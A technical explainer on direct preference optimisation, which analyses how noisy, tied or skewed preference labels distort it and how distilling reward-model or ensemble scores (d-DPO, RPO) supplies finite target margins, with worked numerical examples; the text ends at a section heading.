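# Reward models and reward model ensembles as regularisers for direct preference optimisation on noisy preference data

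## Background: preference data, reward models and the implicit reward of a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. People, or another AI model, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the marked responses more probable relative to the others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then have the language model generate text and adjust it towards high scores. DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor the generated text, and it spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that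 used DPO or a variant.

The results of direct preference optimisation depend heavily on the comparisons, which may be few, wrong or skewed. One remedy is to bring back the reward model as a regulariser, which keeps training from fitting accidents of the data. Developers train one or more reward models on the comparisons, then train the language model, still on a fixed dataset, so that the preferences implied by its probabilities match the reward models' scores. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Several reward models trained for the same job form an ensemble, and developers combine or compare their outputs.

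### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The mark is relative, so both responses may be correct or both wrong, as Lambert notes. Some early RLHF projects had annotators rate each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but developers then kept only which response was preferred. Many pairs now involve no human. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller.

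To learn from such marks, one needs a link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a judge picks one over the other. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The margin is the difference between the two responses' rewards. At a margin of 0, the two responses are equally likely to be preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred at a margin of 1 and an 88% chance at a margin of 2. Certainty would require an infinite margin. Because these probabilities depend only on the margin, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

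An explicit reward model is a separate model that produces these numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for a whole response. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over pairs with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 for a pair with a margin of 2 in the right direction and 2.13 for a pair with the same margin in the wrong direction. Lambert reports that developers commonly stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

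### From a reward to a policy, and back

A policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which training starts. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

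averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it has seen, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a term that does not depend on $\pi$, that average is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

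$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The partition function $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for text because it requires summing over every possible response.

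DPO rests on reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and it drops out when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which one can compute for any policy from two probabilities. Nothing is lost by dropping the other term: Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by an amount per prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Putting the implicit reward into the reward model's training loss yields the DPO loss:

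$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO therefore trains the policy itself as a reward model. Its only signal is which response was preferred, whereas an explicit reward model can also estimate by how much. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this difference by treating DPO as the special case in which the target margin is infinite.

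### A worked example

Suppose an annotator chose response A over response B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.04. After some training, the policy gives them 0.02 and 0.03. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the implicit rewards are as follows.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's probability | 0.01 | 0.04 |
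| Trained policy's probability | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Logarithm of trained over reference | 0.693 | −0.288 |
| Implicit reward (times 0.5) | 0.347 | −0.144 |

The implicit margin is 0.347 + 0.144, or about 0.49. Since $\sigma(0.49)$ is 0.62, the policy predicts that a judge will pick A over B 62% of the time. Before training, the policy and reference were the same, so the margin was 0 and the prediction was 50%. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.48.

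Whole responses have far smaller probabilities than these, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text). Small changes per token therefore add up in the log-ratio. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Rafailov and colleagues use by default, a margin of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 20. If both responses are 100 tokens long, making each token of A about 10% more probable and each token of B about 10% less probable is enough.

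The margin can be positive while the policy still favours B. In the example, the policy gives B one and a half times A's probability because the reference policy favoured B four to one. At the optimum, the log-odds of A over B equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the true reward margin divided by $\beta$, so the true margin in the example would have to exceed 0.69 for even the optimal policy to favour A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and conclude that the two methods are equivalent only where the optimal policy ranks the chosen response first. That seems too strong, because the algebra above holds whichever response is more probable. But they are right to warn that DPO measures change relative to the reference policy, so a poor reference can leave the worse response more probable even as the loss falls.

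### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The RLHF objective uses the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the forward version penalises the policy for giving too little probability to what the reference supports, while the reverse version discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference.

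Forward and reverse KL divergence can differ greatly. If a reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy gives one of them 99%, the reverse divergence is 0.64 and the forward divergence is 1.61. If the trained policy gives the other response only one chance in a million, the reverse divergence rises to 0.69, its maximum in this case, while the forward divergence reaches 6.2 and has no upper limit. Forward KL therefore penalises a policy much more strongly for abandoning responses that its reference would have given. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) uses it for this purpose in its "pessimistic" variants of DPO, although the objective it starts from contains reverse KL.

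### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses. Online training samples new responses from the policy as it changes, and a reward model or a human evaluates them. RLHF in its original form is online, and DPO is offline. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction.

In the method of Rafailov and colleagues, the fixed responses come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. When the model behind a dataset is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference policy on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. Even if the dataset matches the policy well at first, the policy starts to produce responses that no pair covers as training proceeds. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online variants can reveal ranking mistakes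 that fixed comparisons do not.

Collecting fresh preference data costs money because a judge has to label new responses in every round. As a compromise, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) generates one batch of responses from the model before DPO begins. Lambert reviews several comparisons, finds that DPO performs only slightly worse than online reinforcement learning, and thinks that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO's many variants. Reward distillation is also offline. Fisch and colleagues point out that one can score the whole dataset once before training, then train almost exactly as in DPO.

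### Four ways in which preference data can be unreliable

**Random flips** reverse labels for reasons unrelated to the responses, such as fatigue or a slip of the hand. Researchers simulate them by flipping a share of labels at random; *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests rates of 0%, 20% and 40% on dialogue and summarisation data. Flips weaken a preference but don't reverse it if they affect fewer than half the labels. If judges would pick a response 90% of the time and 20% of labels flip, the response wins 74% of recorded comparisons, and the inferred reward margin shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0. With enough labels per pair, the right order would still emerge, but preference datasets typically have only one or a few.

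Annotators may have to pick a winner between two responses that are about equally good because the form has no option for a tie, as with the eight-point scale. If the true margin is 0.1, the better response wins 52% of the time, yet the dataset records the result like any other win. Human mistakes seem to be concentrated in these close pairs. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026), a study of image segmentation, reports that people disagreed with a computed measure of quality on 16% of the hard pairs. That figure may not apply to text, where there is seldom a measure to check against. Not all disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from annotators' differing beliefs and experience.

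Systematic annotator errors lean in one direction. Lambert lists known tendencies of judges to favour long answers, familiar formatting, flattery and a strong opening. Collecting more labels from the same judges only reinforces these errors. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this kind of error with a teacher that scores responses using weights tilted away from the true ones. Even with no added annotator noise, more of the teacher's labels are wrong as the tilt increases.

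Whether label errors are random or systematic matters in practice. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips labels in a dialogue dataset according to length, so that shorter responses look better. Once flips reach 20%, Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, does worse than plain DPO. This is one experiment with a small model, but it shows that a method designed for noise in general may fail when the noise has a pattern. Papers also don't always use "systematic" in the same sense. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses it for annotators who consistently misjudge how strong a preference is, but simulates them by moving each label one step up or down with equal probability, so the errors have no consistent direction.

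**Selection bias.** A preference dataset can mislead even when every label is correct, because of how its pairs were selected. Fisch and colleagues constructed such data by training a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, then relabelling all the pairs with it and treating its labels as ground truth. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. From these pairs they drew training sets of 30,000 in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. In the 20% set, the shorter summary usually won, so a model trained on it could easily learn to treat brevity as a sign of quality.

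The length-based flips in *Learning Where It Matters* push a model towards the same false lesson, but a careful second annotator could correct them, whereas even a perfect annotator would change no labels in the data of Fisch and colleagues.

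## How DPO goes wrong on scarce or unreliable preferences

Mislabelled or skewed pairs would distort what any method learned from them. DPO has a further weakness even when every label is right. Its loss on a pair with a single label is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the policy's implicit margin in favour of the chosen response. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.0067 at 5, so no finite margin minimises it.

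### One label or many

Suppose instead that many judges label the same pair and 20% of them disagree with the rest. The average loss is then

$$-0.8\,\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-m).$$

When 80% of a pair's labels prefer the same response, the derivative of the average DPO loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - 0.8$, so the minimum lies at $m = \log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The labels that disagree keep the optimal margin finite. With a single label, or five unanimous ones, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A pair on which judges would split 52 to 48 therefore gets the same infinite target margin as a pair with an obvious winner if each has only one label.

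Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because $\beta$ only sets how far the policy must move to reach a given margin, and an infinite margin requires an infinite difference between the log-ratios at any $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues, building on an argument by Azar and colleagues, conclude that $\beta$ can slow the optimiser but not change where it ends up. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) partly for this reason. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises their case as being that DPO overfits near-deterministic preferences at the expense of the KL penalty. The penalty remains effective in RLHF, because a reward model with finite scores leads to an optimal policy a finite distance from the reference.

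### Optima that abandon the training data

Fisch and colleagues formalise the problem in a simplified setting with no prompts, no response in more than one pair, and a free policy parameter for every response. Their Proposition 1 states that, for any positive $\beta$, every policy that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every training pair. This follows because the pairs share no responses, so one can raise each margin without changing the others, and each pair's loss approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity.

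An infinite margin fixes the ratio between two probabilities but constrains their size very little. By Corollary 1, the minimisers are the policies that give the rejected responses zero probability and each chosen response a probability above zero, however small. The remaining probability may go to any response that never lost a comparison, including responses that appear nowhere in the data.

In the earlier worked example, for instance, the reference policy gives the chosen response A a probability of 0.01 and the rejected response B a probability of 0.04, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

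| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of B | 0.0001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Probability of all other responses | 0.0099 | 0.9999 |
| Implicit margin | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| DPO loss | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

The second policy almost never gives the answer that the annotator preferred, yet its loss is a hundred times lower. Nothing in the loss prevents the other responses from being gibberish. The corollary implies that such a policy is optimal, but so is one that always answers A. The loss doesn't distinguish between them, so whether training finds such a policy depends on the starting point, the optimiser and the structure of the network.

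These assumptions are often realistic. Labels are scarce in practice, and Fisch and colleagues point out that policies have far more parameters than there are pairs. Pairs without shared responses are also common. For instance, in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) sampled eight responses to each prompt and grouped them into four separate pairs. Sharing responses between pairs would not solve the problem on its own. If the first response loses to the second and the second to the third, all the gaps can still grow without limit, and only contradictory labels or a cycle of preferences would stop them.

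The assumption that each response has its own free parameter is much less realistic. A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same weights, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. Training also usually stops after one or a few passes through the data, well short of any optimum.

### How the chosen response can lose probability

Shared parameters can also cause problems, as Fisch and colleagues show with a bag-of-words policy, which has one weight per word and draws the words of a response independently. Each step of DPO training changes a word's weight in proportion to how many more times the word occurs in the chosen response than in the rejected one. The weights of words that occur equally often in both do not change, so these words lose probability as words more frequent in the chosen response gain it.

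In this example, the vocabulary has four words, the chosen response is "the cat sat", and the rejected response is "the dog sat". All weights start at zero. Training raises the weight of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the untrained policy as the reference, the values change as follows.

| Weight of "cat" | DPO loss | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" | KL divergence from the reference |
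|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.41 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.0005% | 75% | 3.0 |

The chosen response's probability rises slightly at first and then mostly disappears, while the DPO loss falls throughout. The early rise is compatible with Fisch and colleagues' Proposition 2, which proves a steady decline only for an upper bound on that probability. Their Proposition 3 shows that probability moves to the sequence that repeats the word most over-represented in the chosen response.

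The damage is worst when the two responses are similar. If the rejected response had been "a dog ran", all three words of "the cat sat" would have gained equally, and its probability would have risen from 0.5% towards 3.7%. Stopping early is therefore a compromise, because a number of steps that suits very different responses may be too many for responses that differ by a word or two.

A modern language model doesn't have to fail this crudely, because it can make "cat" more probable after "the" without making it more probable everywhere. But Fisch and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Pal and colleagues from 2024, in which chosen responses did become less probable during DPO.

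### The gradient on a wrong label

None of this required a wrong label. To see what a wrong one adds, consider the gradient of the DPO loss on a single pair, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves the policy against the gradient of the loss, which makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales the step and is largest where the policy disagrees with the label. Suppose the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the better of two responses by a margin of 2. If the label is right, the weight is 0.12. If the label is flipped, the margin in favour of the "chosen" response is −2 and the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as large.

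When a pair has many labels, this weighting leads to the correct answer. At a margin of 1.39, each label from the 80% majority has a weight of 0.2 and each label from the minority has a weight of 0.8, so their opposing gradients cancel out. When a pair's only label is wrong, only what the policy learns from other pairs can counteract it. Removing the weight isn't a remedy, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it.

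*InfoPO* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argue that there is a further problem inside the brackets. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so they infer that updates become much stronger for a rejected response whose probability is already low. This seems overstated, because in a language model the gradient of the probability shrinks along with the probability, and a small denominator alone doesn't make the quotient explode. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* argues more convincingly that other completions may gain probability when an improbable rejected response keeps declining. On a mislabelled pair, the declining response is the better one.

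### How many labels are wrong

Gao and colleagues collected published estimates of how often preference labels contradict a more trusted label, such as an expert's.

| Source of the labels | Task or dataset | Share of contradicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (general questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena (user conversations) | 22–36% |
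| AI judges | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 35% |

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) quotes an earlier estimate of 25–30% for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of dialogues from Anthropic.

These are rates of disagreement, which probably overstate the rate of error. For example, if two labellers each mislabel 15% of pairs, independently, they will disagree on about 25% of them.

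Mislabelled pairs are hard to identify when each pair has only one label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the lowest possible error rate for detecting flipped labels when each label has a 50% chance of being flipped. Even with perfect knowledge of the true margin, one would misjudge whether a label was flipped 27% of the time at a margin of 1 and 12% of the time at a margin of 2. Identifying every flip in a dataset requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, the required margin is about 10, at which judges would almost never disagree.

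Less is known about ties, because a form that forces a choice doesn't record them. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) measured the effect of ties by replacing up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated scores, with pairs whose two scores were equal. Their method changes the DPO loss to allow for ties. As the share of ties grew, its win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose by about ten points, to 68.5%. This suggests that DPO handles ties badly, but the comparison doesn't show how much worse DPO itself became. There are also few published figures on how common ties are in ordinary data.

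### How performance falls as noise rises

Gao and colleagues made an early attempt to measure systematically how much noisy labels harm DPO. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, then used DPO to train a language model with 770 million parameters on labels with controlled amounts of error. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model was still better than the starting model at 45% noise, and was worse only when the labels were completely random.

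They also found that stronger KL regularisation, through a higher $\beta$, did not reduce the damage and sometimes made it worse, as one would expect if $\beta$ cannot correct the target. At the same noise rate, the harm did not differ significantly between uniform flips, errors concentrated on close pairs and errors from an imprecise reward model. None of these errors consistently favoured one kind of response, however, so the finding doesn't extend to systematic errors such as a preference for length.

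In more recent experiments, the decline also begins early. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and compared it with one trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

| Labels flipped at random | Win rate of DPO against DPO on unflipped labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

This comparison is stricter than the one by Gao and colleagues, who measured win rates against the model before preference training, so the two sets of win rates can't be compared directly. Some of the labels were presumably wrong even before any were flipped. If 20% were, flipping 30% of all labels at random would bring the total to 38%.

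The pattern also holds on other data. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that every method got worse and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair, and found that accuracy fell sharply for all the existing methods it tested, most of all for DPO and its relative SimPO. Both papers, like that of Luo and colleagues, introduce a competitor to DPO, which is a reason to trust the direction of the results more than the size of the gaps between methods.

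If a single wrong label has an infinite target, why does moderate noise do only moderate harm? Im and Li offer an explanation. They study a case in which the response is a single token and the model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters on a sphere. One token is right for the first cluster and the other token for the second. Each label flips with probability $\epsilon$, and training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The theorem concerns the share of new pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. If the clusters are far enough apart, this share is very likely to stay below

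$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of the representations, $\gamma$ a measure of how tight the clusters are, and $c$ a constant. With tight clusters and plenty of data, then, DPO can tolerate almost any noise rate below one half. With looser clusters, the data needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10% to 40% noise would multiply it by 16.

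Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama models on statements about an AI's dispositions. The models stayed accurate at higher noise rates on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two clusters were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were close. An instruction-tuned model separated the clusters better than its base model and was more robust to noise.

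Fisch and colleagues reach a different result because their setting has a free parameter for every response, so no pair can correct another and each wrong label decides the result for its own pair. In Im and Li's setting, every pair bears on the same boundary between two clusters, so the labels act like votes on one question and the majority prevails. Real preference data must lie somewhere in between. Broad qualities such as politeness recur in thousands of pairs, whereas only one label may show whether a particular answer to a particular question is good. Im and Li also measure only the ranking of given answers. Their theorem does not limit the probability of responses outside the pairs, where Fisch and colleagues find the worst failures.

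### Signs during training

The easiest sign to check is a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, if it is logged separately from the probability of the rejected ones. The margin can rise despite this fall. In the bag-of-words example, it rose from 0 to 3 while the chosen response lost nearly 90% of its probability. A modest decline may be harmless, since the probability could have moved to better responses that the dataset lacks. Sampling from the policy is the only way to find out where it went.

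A second sign is growing KL divergence from the reference policy, but it is ambiguous because a good policy also moves away from its reference. In the earlier example, a policy that always gave answer A would have a divergence of 4.6. Divergence is a warning when it keeps growing after the quality of sampled responses has stopped improving. It too has to be measured on responses sampled from the policy. If the log-ratios are averaged over responses in the dataset instead, the result is negative when the policy has made those responses much less likely than they are under the reference, and a true KL divergence is never negative.

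Validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs held out from training, is a poor guide to quality because, like the training loss, it depends only on margins. It is therefore lower for the second policy in the table of A and B than for the first. Wrong labels among the held-out pairs distort it further. Suppose that 20% of the labels are flipped and that a policy ranks every pair correctly. Its loss is 0.51 if the margin on each pair is 1 and 0.65 if the margin is 3, although the rankings are equally good.

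Even accuracy on clean pairs can fail to reflect the quality of generated text. Luo and colleagues found that two noise-correcting variants of DPO won more than half of the response comparisons against DPO trained on unflipped labels, although their accuracy on clean preference pairs was slightly lower. Selection bias can be even harder to notice, because held-out pairs from the same source have the same bias. A policy that learned from Fisch and colleagues' 20% set to prefer short responses would score well on other pairs sampled the same way.

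## Transferring the scores of one reward model into a policy

An explicit reward model can supply the finite target margin that DPO lacks on pairs with one label. Fisch and colleagues call the resulting method distilled DPO, or d-DPO. It has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Score both responses in every pair once.
3. Store the difference between the two scores, the explicit margin, alongside the pair.
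4. Train the policy until its implicit margin on each pair matches the stored one.

Only the last step involves the policy, which needs nothing from the reward model except its scores. The two models can therefore differ in size and training settings. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, both started from PaLM 2 XS, a small model, but the reward model trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 64 and the policy for 10,000 steps on batches of 16.

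### The squared loss

For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss in the fourth step is

$$\left(\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)^2.$$

The first bracket is the stored explicit margin, which stays fixed during training. The second is the policy's implicit margin, the same quantity as in the DPO loss. The loss is zero when the two margins are equal and grows with the square of their difference. If the implicit margin exceeds the explicit one, training reduces it, whereas under DPO a larger margin always lowers the loss.

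As in DPO, the loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the partition function cancels. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both brackets and leaves the square unchanged, so the loss doesn't use the label. Labels affect the policy only through the reward model, so developers can also train on unlabelled pairs, such as two fresh samples from the reference policy.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

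Fisch and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that any policy that minimises the squared loss of this regression also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward, for any positive $\beta$. They assume that the reference policy gives every possible response some probability, that every response has a fixed and finite reward, and that the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible pair of responses.

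The RLHF optimum is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so its implicit margins equal the explicit margins. Its loss is therefore zero on every pair, and no policy can do better. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so it must give any two responses the same probability ratio as the RLHF optimum does. Two distributions with the same ratios can differ only by a constant factor, and that factor must be one because both sum to one, so the two policies are the same.

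The last step fails if the pairs don't cover all the responses, and for text they never do. Full coverage means that some chain of pairs links every response to the rest. A chain is enough because the ratio of A to B and the ratio of B to C together fix the ratio of A to C, but a response that appears in no pair has no link.

The earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, shows that the loss constrains only the ratio of the two probabilities. With $\beta = 0.5$ and an explicit margin of 0.8 in favour of A, the loss is zero whenever A is 1.24 times as probable as B. A policy that gives A 0.0124 and B 0.01 satisfies this, but so does one that gives them 0.0000124 and 0.00001 and puts almost all of its probability on responses outside the data. Fisch and colleagues show in their Proposition 6 that, for a given probability of the chosen response, the best probability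 for the rejected one is no longer zero, which rules out an infinite ratio. Both responses can still lose probability together, so their statement that a real-valued reward model avoids DPO's degenerate optima is only partly correct.

In practice the finite target still helps, because training can stop once the target is reached. In the bag-of-words example, a target of 0.8 would have stopped training while "the cat sat" still had a probability of 2.2%, before it lost most of its probability. Even then, "cat cat cat" would have reached 11%, because neither the squared loss nor the DPO loss directly penalises a response that appears in no pair.

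### A worked example with a wrong label

Suppose only two responses to a prompt are possible, so one pair gives full coverage. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model scores the first 0.8 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds under the reference policy are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Distillation multiplies them by $e^{0.8/0.5} = e^{1.6}$, or 4.95, which gives odds of 7.43 and a probability of about 0.881 for the first response. The implicit rewards are then $0.5\log(0.881/0.6) = 0.19$ and $0.5\log(0.119/0.4) = -0.61$, which differ by 0.8, as the reward model's scores do.

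Now suppose the annotator mistakenly marked the second response as the winner. DPO then keeps moving probability to the second response until training ends. When the margin reaches 3 in the wrong direction, the first response has a probability of 0.4%. Under distillation, the result depends on how much the mistake influenced the reward model.

| Training signal | Target margin for the first response | Its probability at the optimum |
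|---|---|---|
| Reward model unaffected by the wrong label | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Reward model partly misled | −0.3 | 0.45 |
| Reward model fully misled | −0.8 | 0.23 |
| DPO with the correct label | +∞ | 1 |
| DPO with the wrong label | −∞ | 0 |

Even a reward model that ranks the two responses in the wrong order does limited damage here, provided its margin is modest. But when the label is correct, DPO would end with more probability on the better response than distillation does.

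### Squared distance or Bernoulli KL divergence

The squared difference is only one way to measure the gap between two margins. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which NVIDIA first used to train Nemotron-4 340B, leaves the choice open. Sun and colleagues write its loss as a distance between the implicit margin $a$ and a target $b$, where $b$ is the explicit margin times a scaling factor $\eta$. Besides the squared distance, they use a Bernoulli KL divergence, which first turns each margin into a probability of winning:

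$$\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

Both distances are zero only when $a = b$, but they weigh errors differently. If the policy's margin is 0 and the target is 4, half the squared difference is 8 and the Bernoulli divergence is 0.60. If the margin is 4 and the target is 8, half the squared difference is still 8, but the divergence is only 0.016 because both margins imply near-certainty. The gradients with respect to $a$ are $a - b$ and $\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)$, and the second never exceeds one in absolute value. A single very large score can therefore dominate a batch under the squared loss but not under the Bernoulli divergence. However, the Bernoulli divergence hardly corrects a policy that overshoots an already high target.

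Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the Bernoulli divergence is also the DPO loss averaged over many judges, a share $\sigma(b)$ of whom prefer the first response. The reward model in effect provides this share, which is missing from a dataset with one label per pair.

Several familiar methods use the same target for every pair. As the target $b$ goes to infinity, $\sigma(b)$ goes to one and the second term of the divergence disappears, leaving the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(a)$. The IPO loss is the squared distance to a constant, which Sun and colleagues set to ½ and Fisch and colleagues set to 1. This is a difference of convention that a change in $\beta$ offsets.

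| Method | Distance | Target margin in favour of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Bernoulli KL | Infinite |
| cDPO (DPO with softened labels) | Bernoulli KL | One finite constant for all pairs |
| IPO | Squared | ½ for all pairs |
| d-DPO | Squared | The reward model's margin, which may be negative |
| RPO with Bernoulli KL | Bernoulli KL | $\eta$ times the reward model's margin, which may be negative |

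If judges would split 52 to 48 on a pair, the true margin is 0.08. IPO's constant target is several times too large for such a pair, though far less harmful than an infinite one. If the label is wrong, IPO and cDPO train the policy towards a finite margin in the wrong direction. Only a target that varies from pair to pair can favour the response that the label marks as worse.

### RPO's ablations

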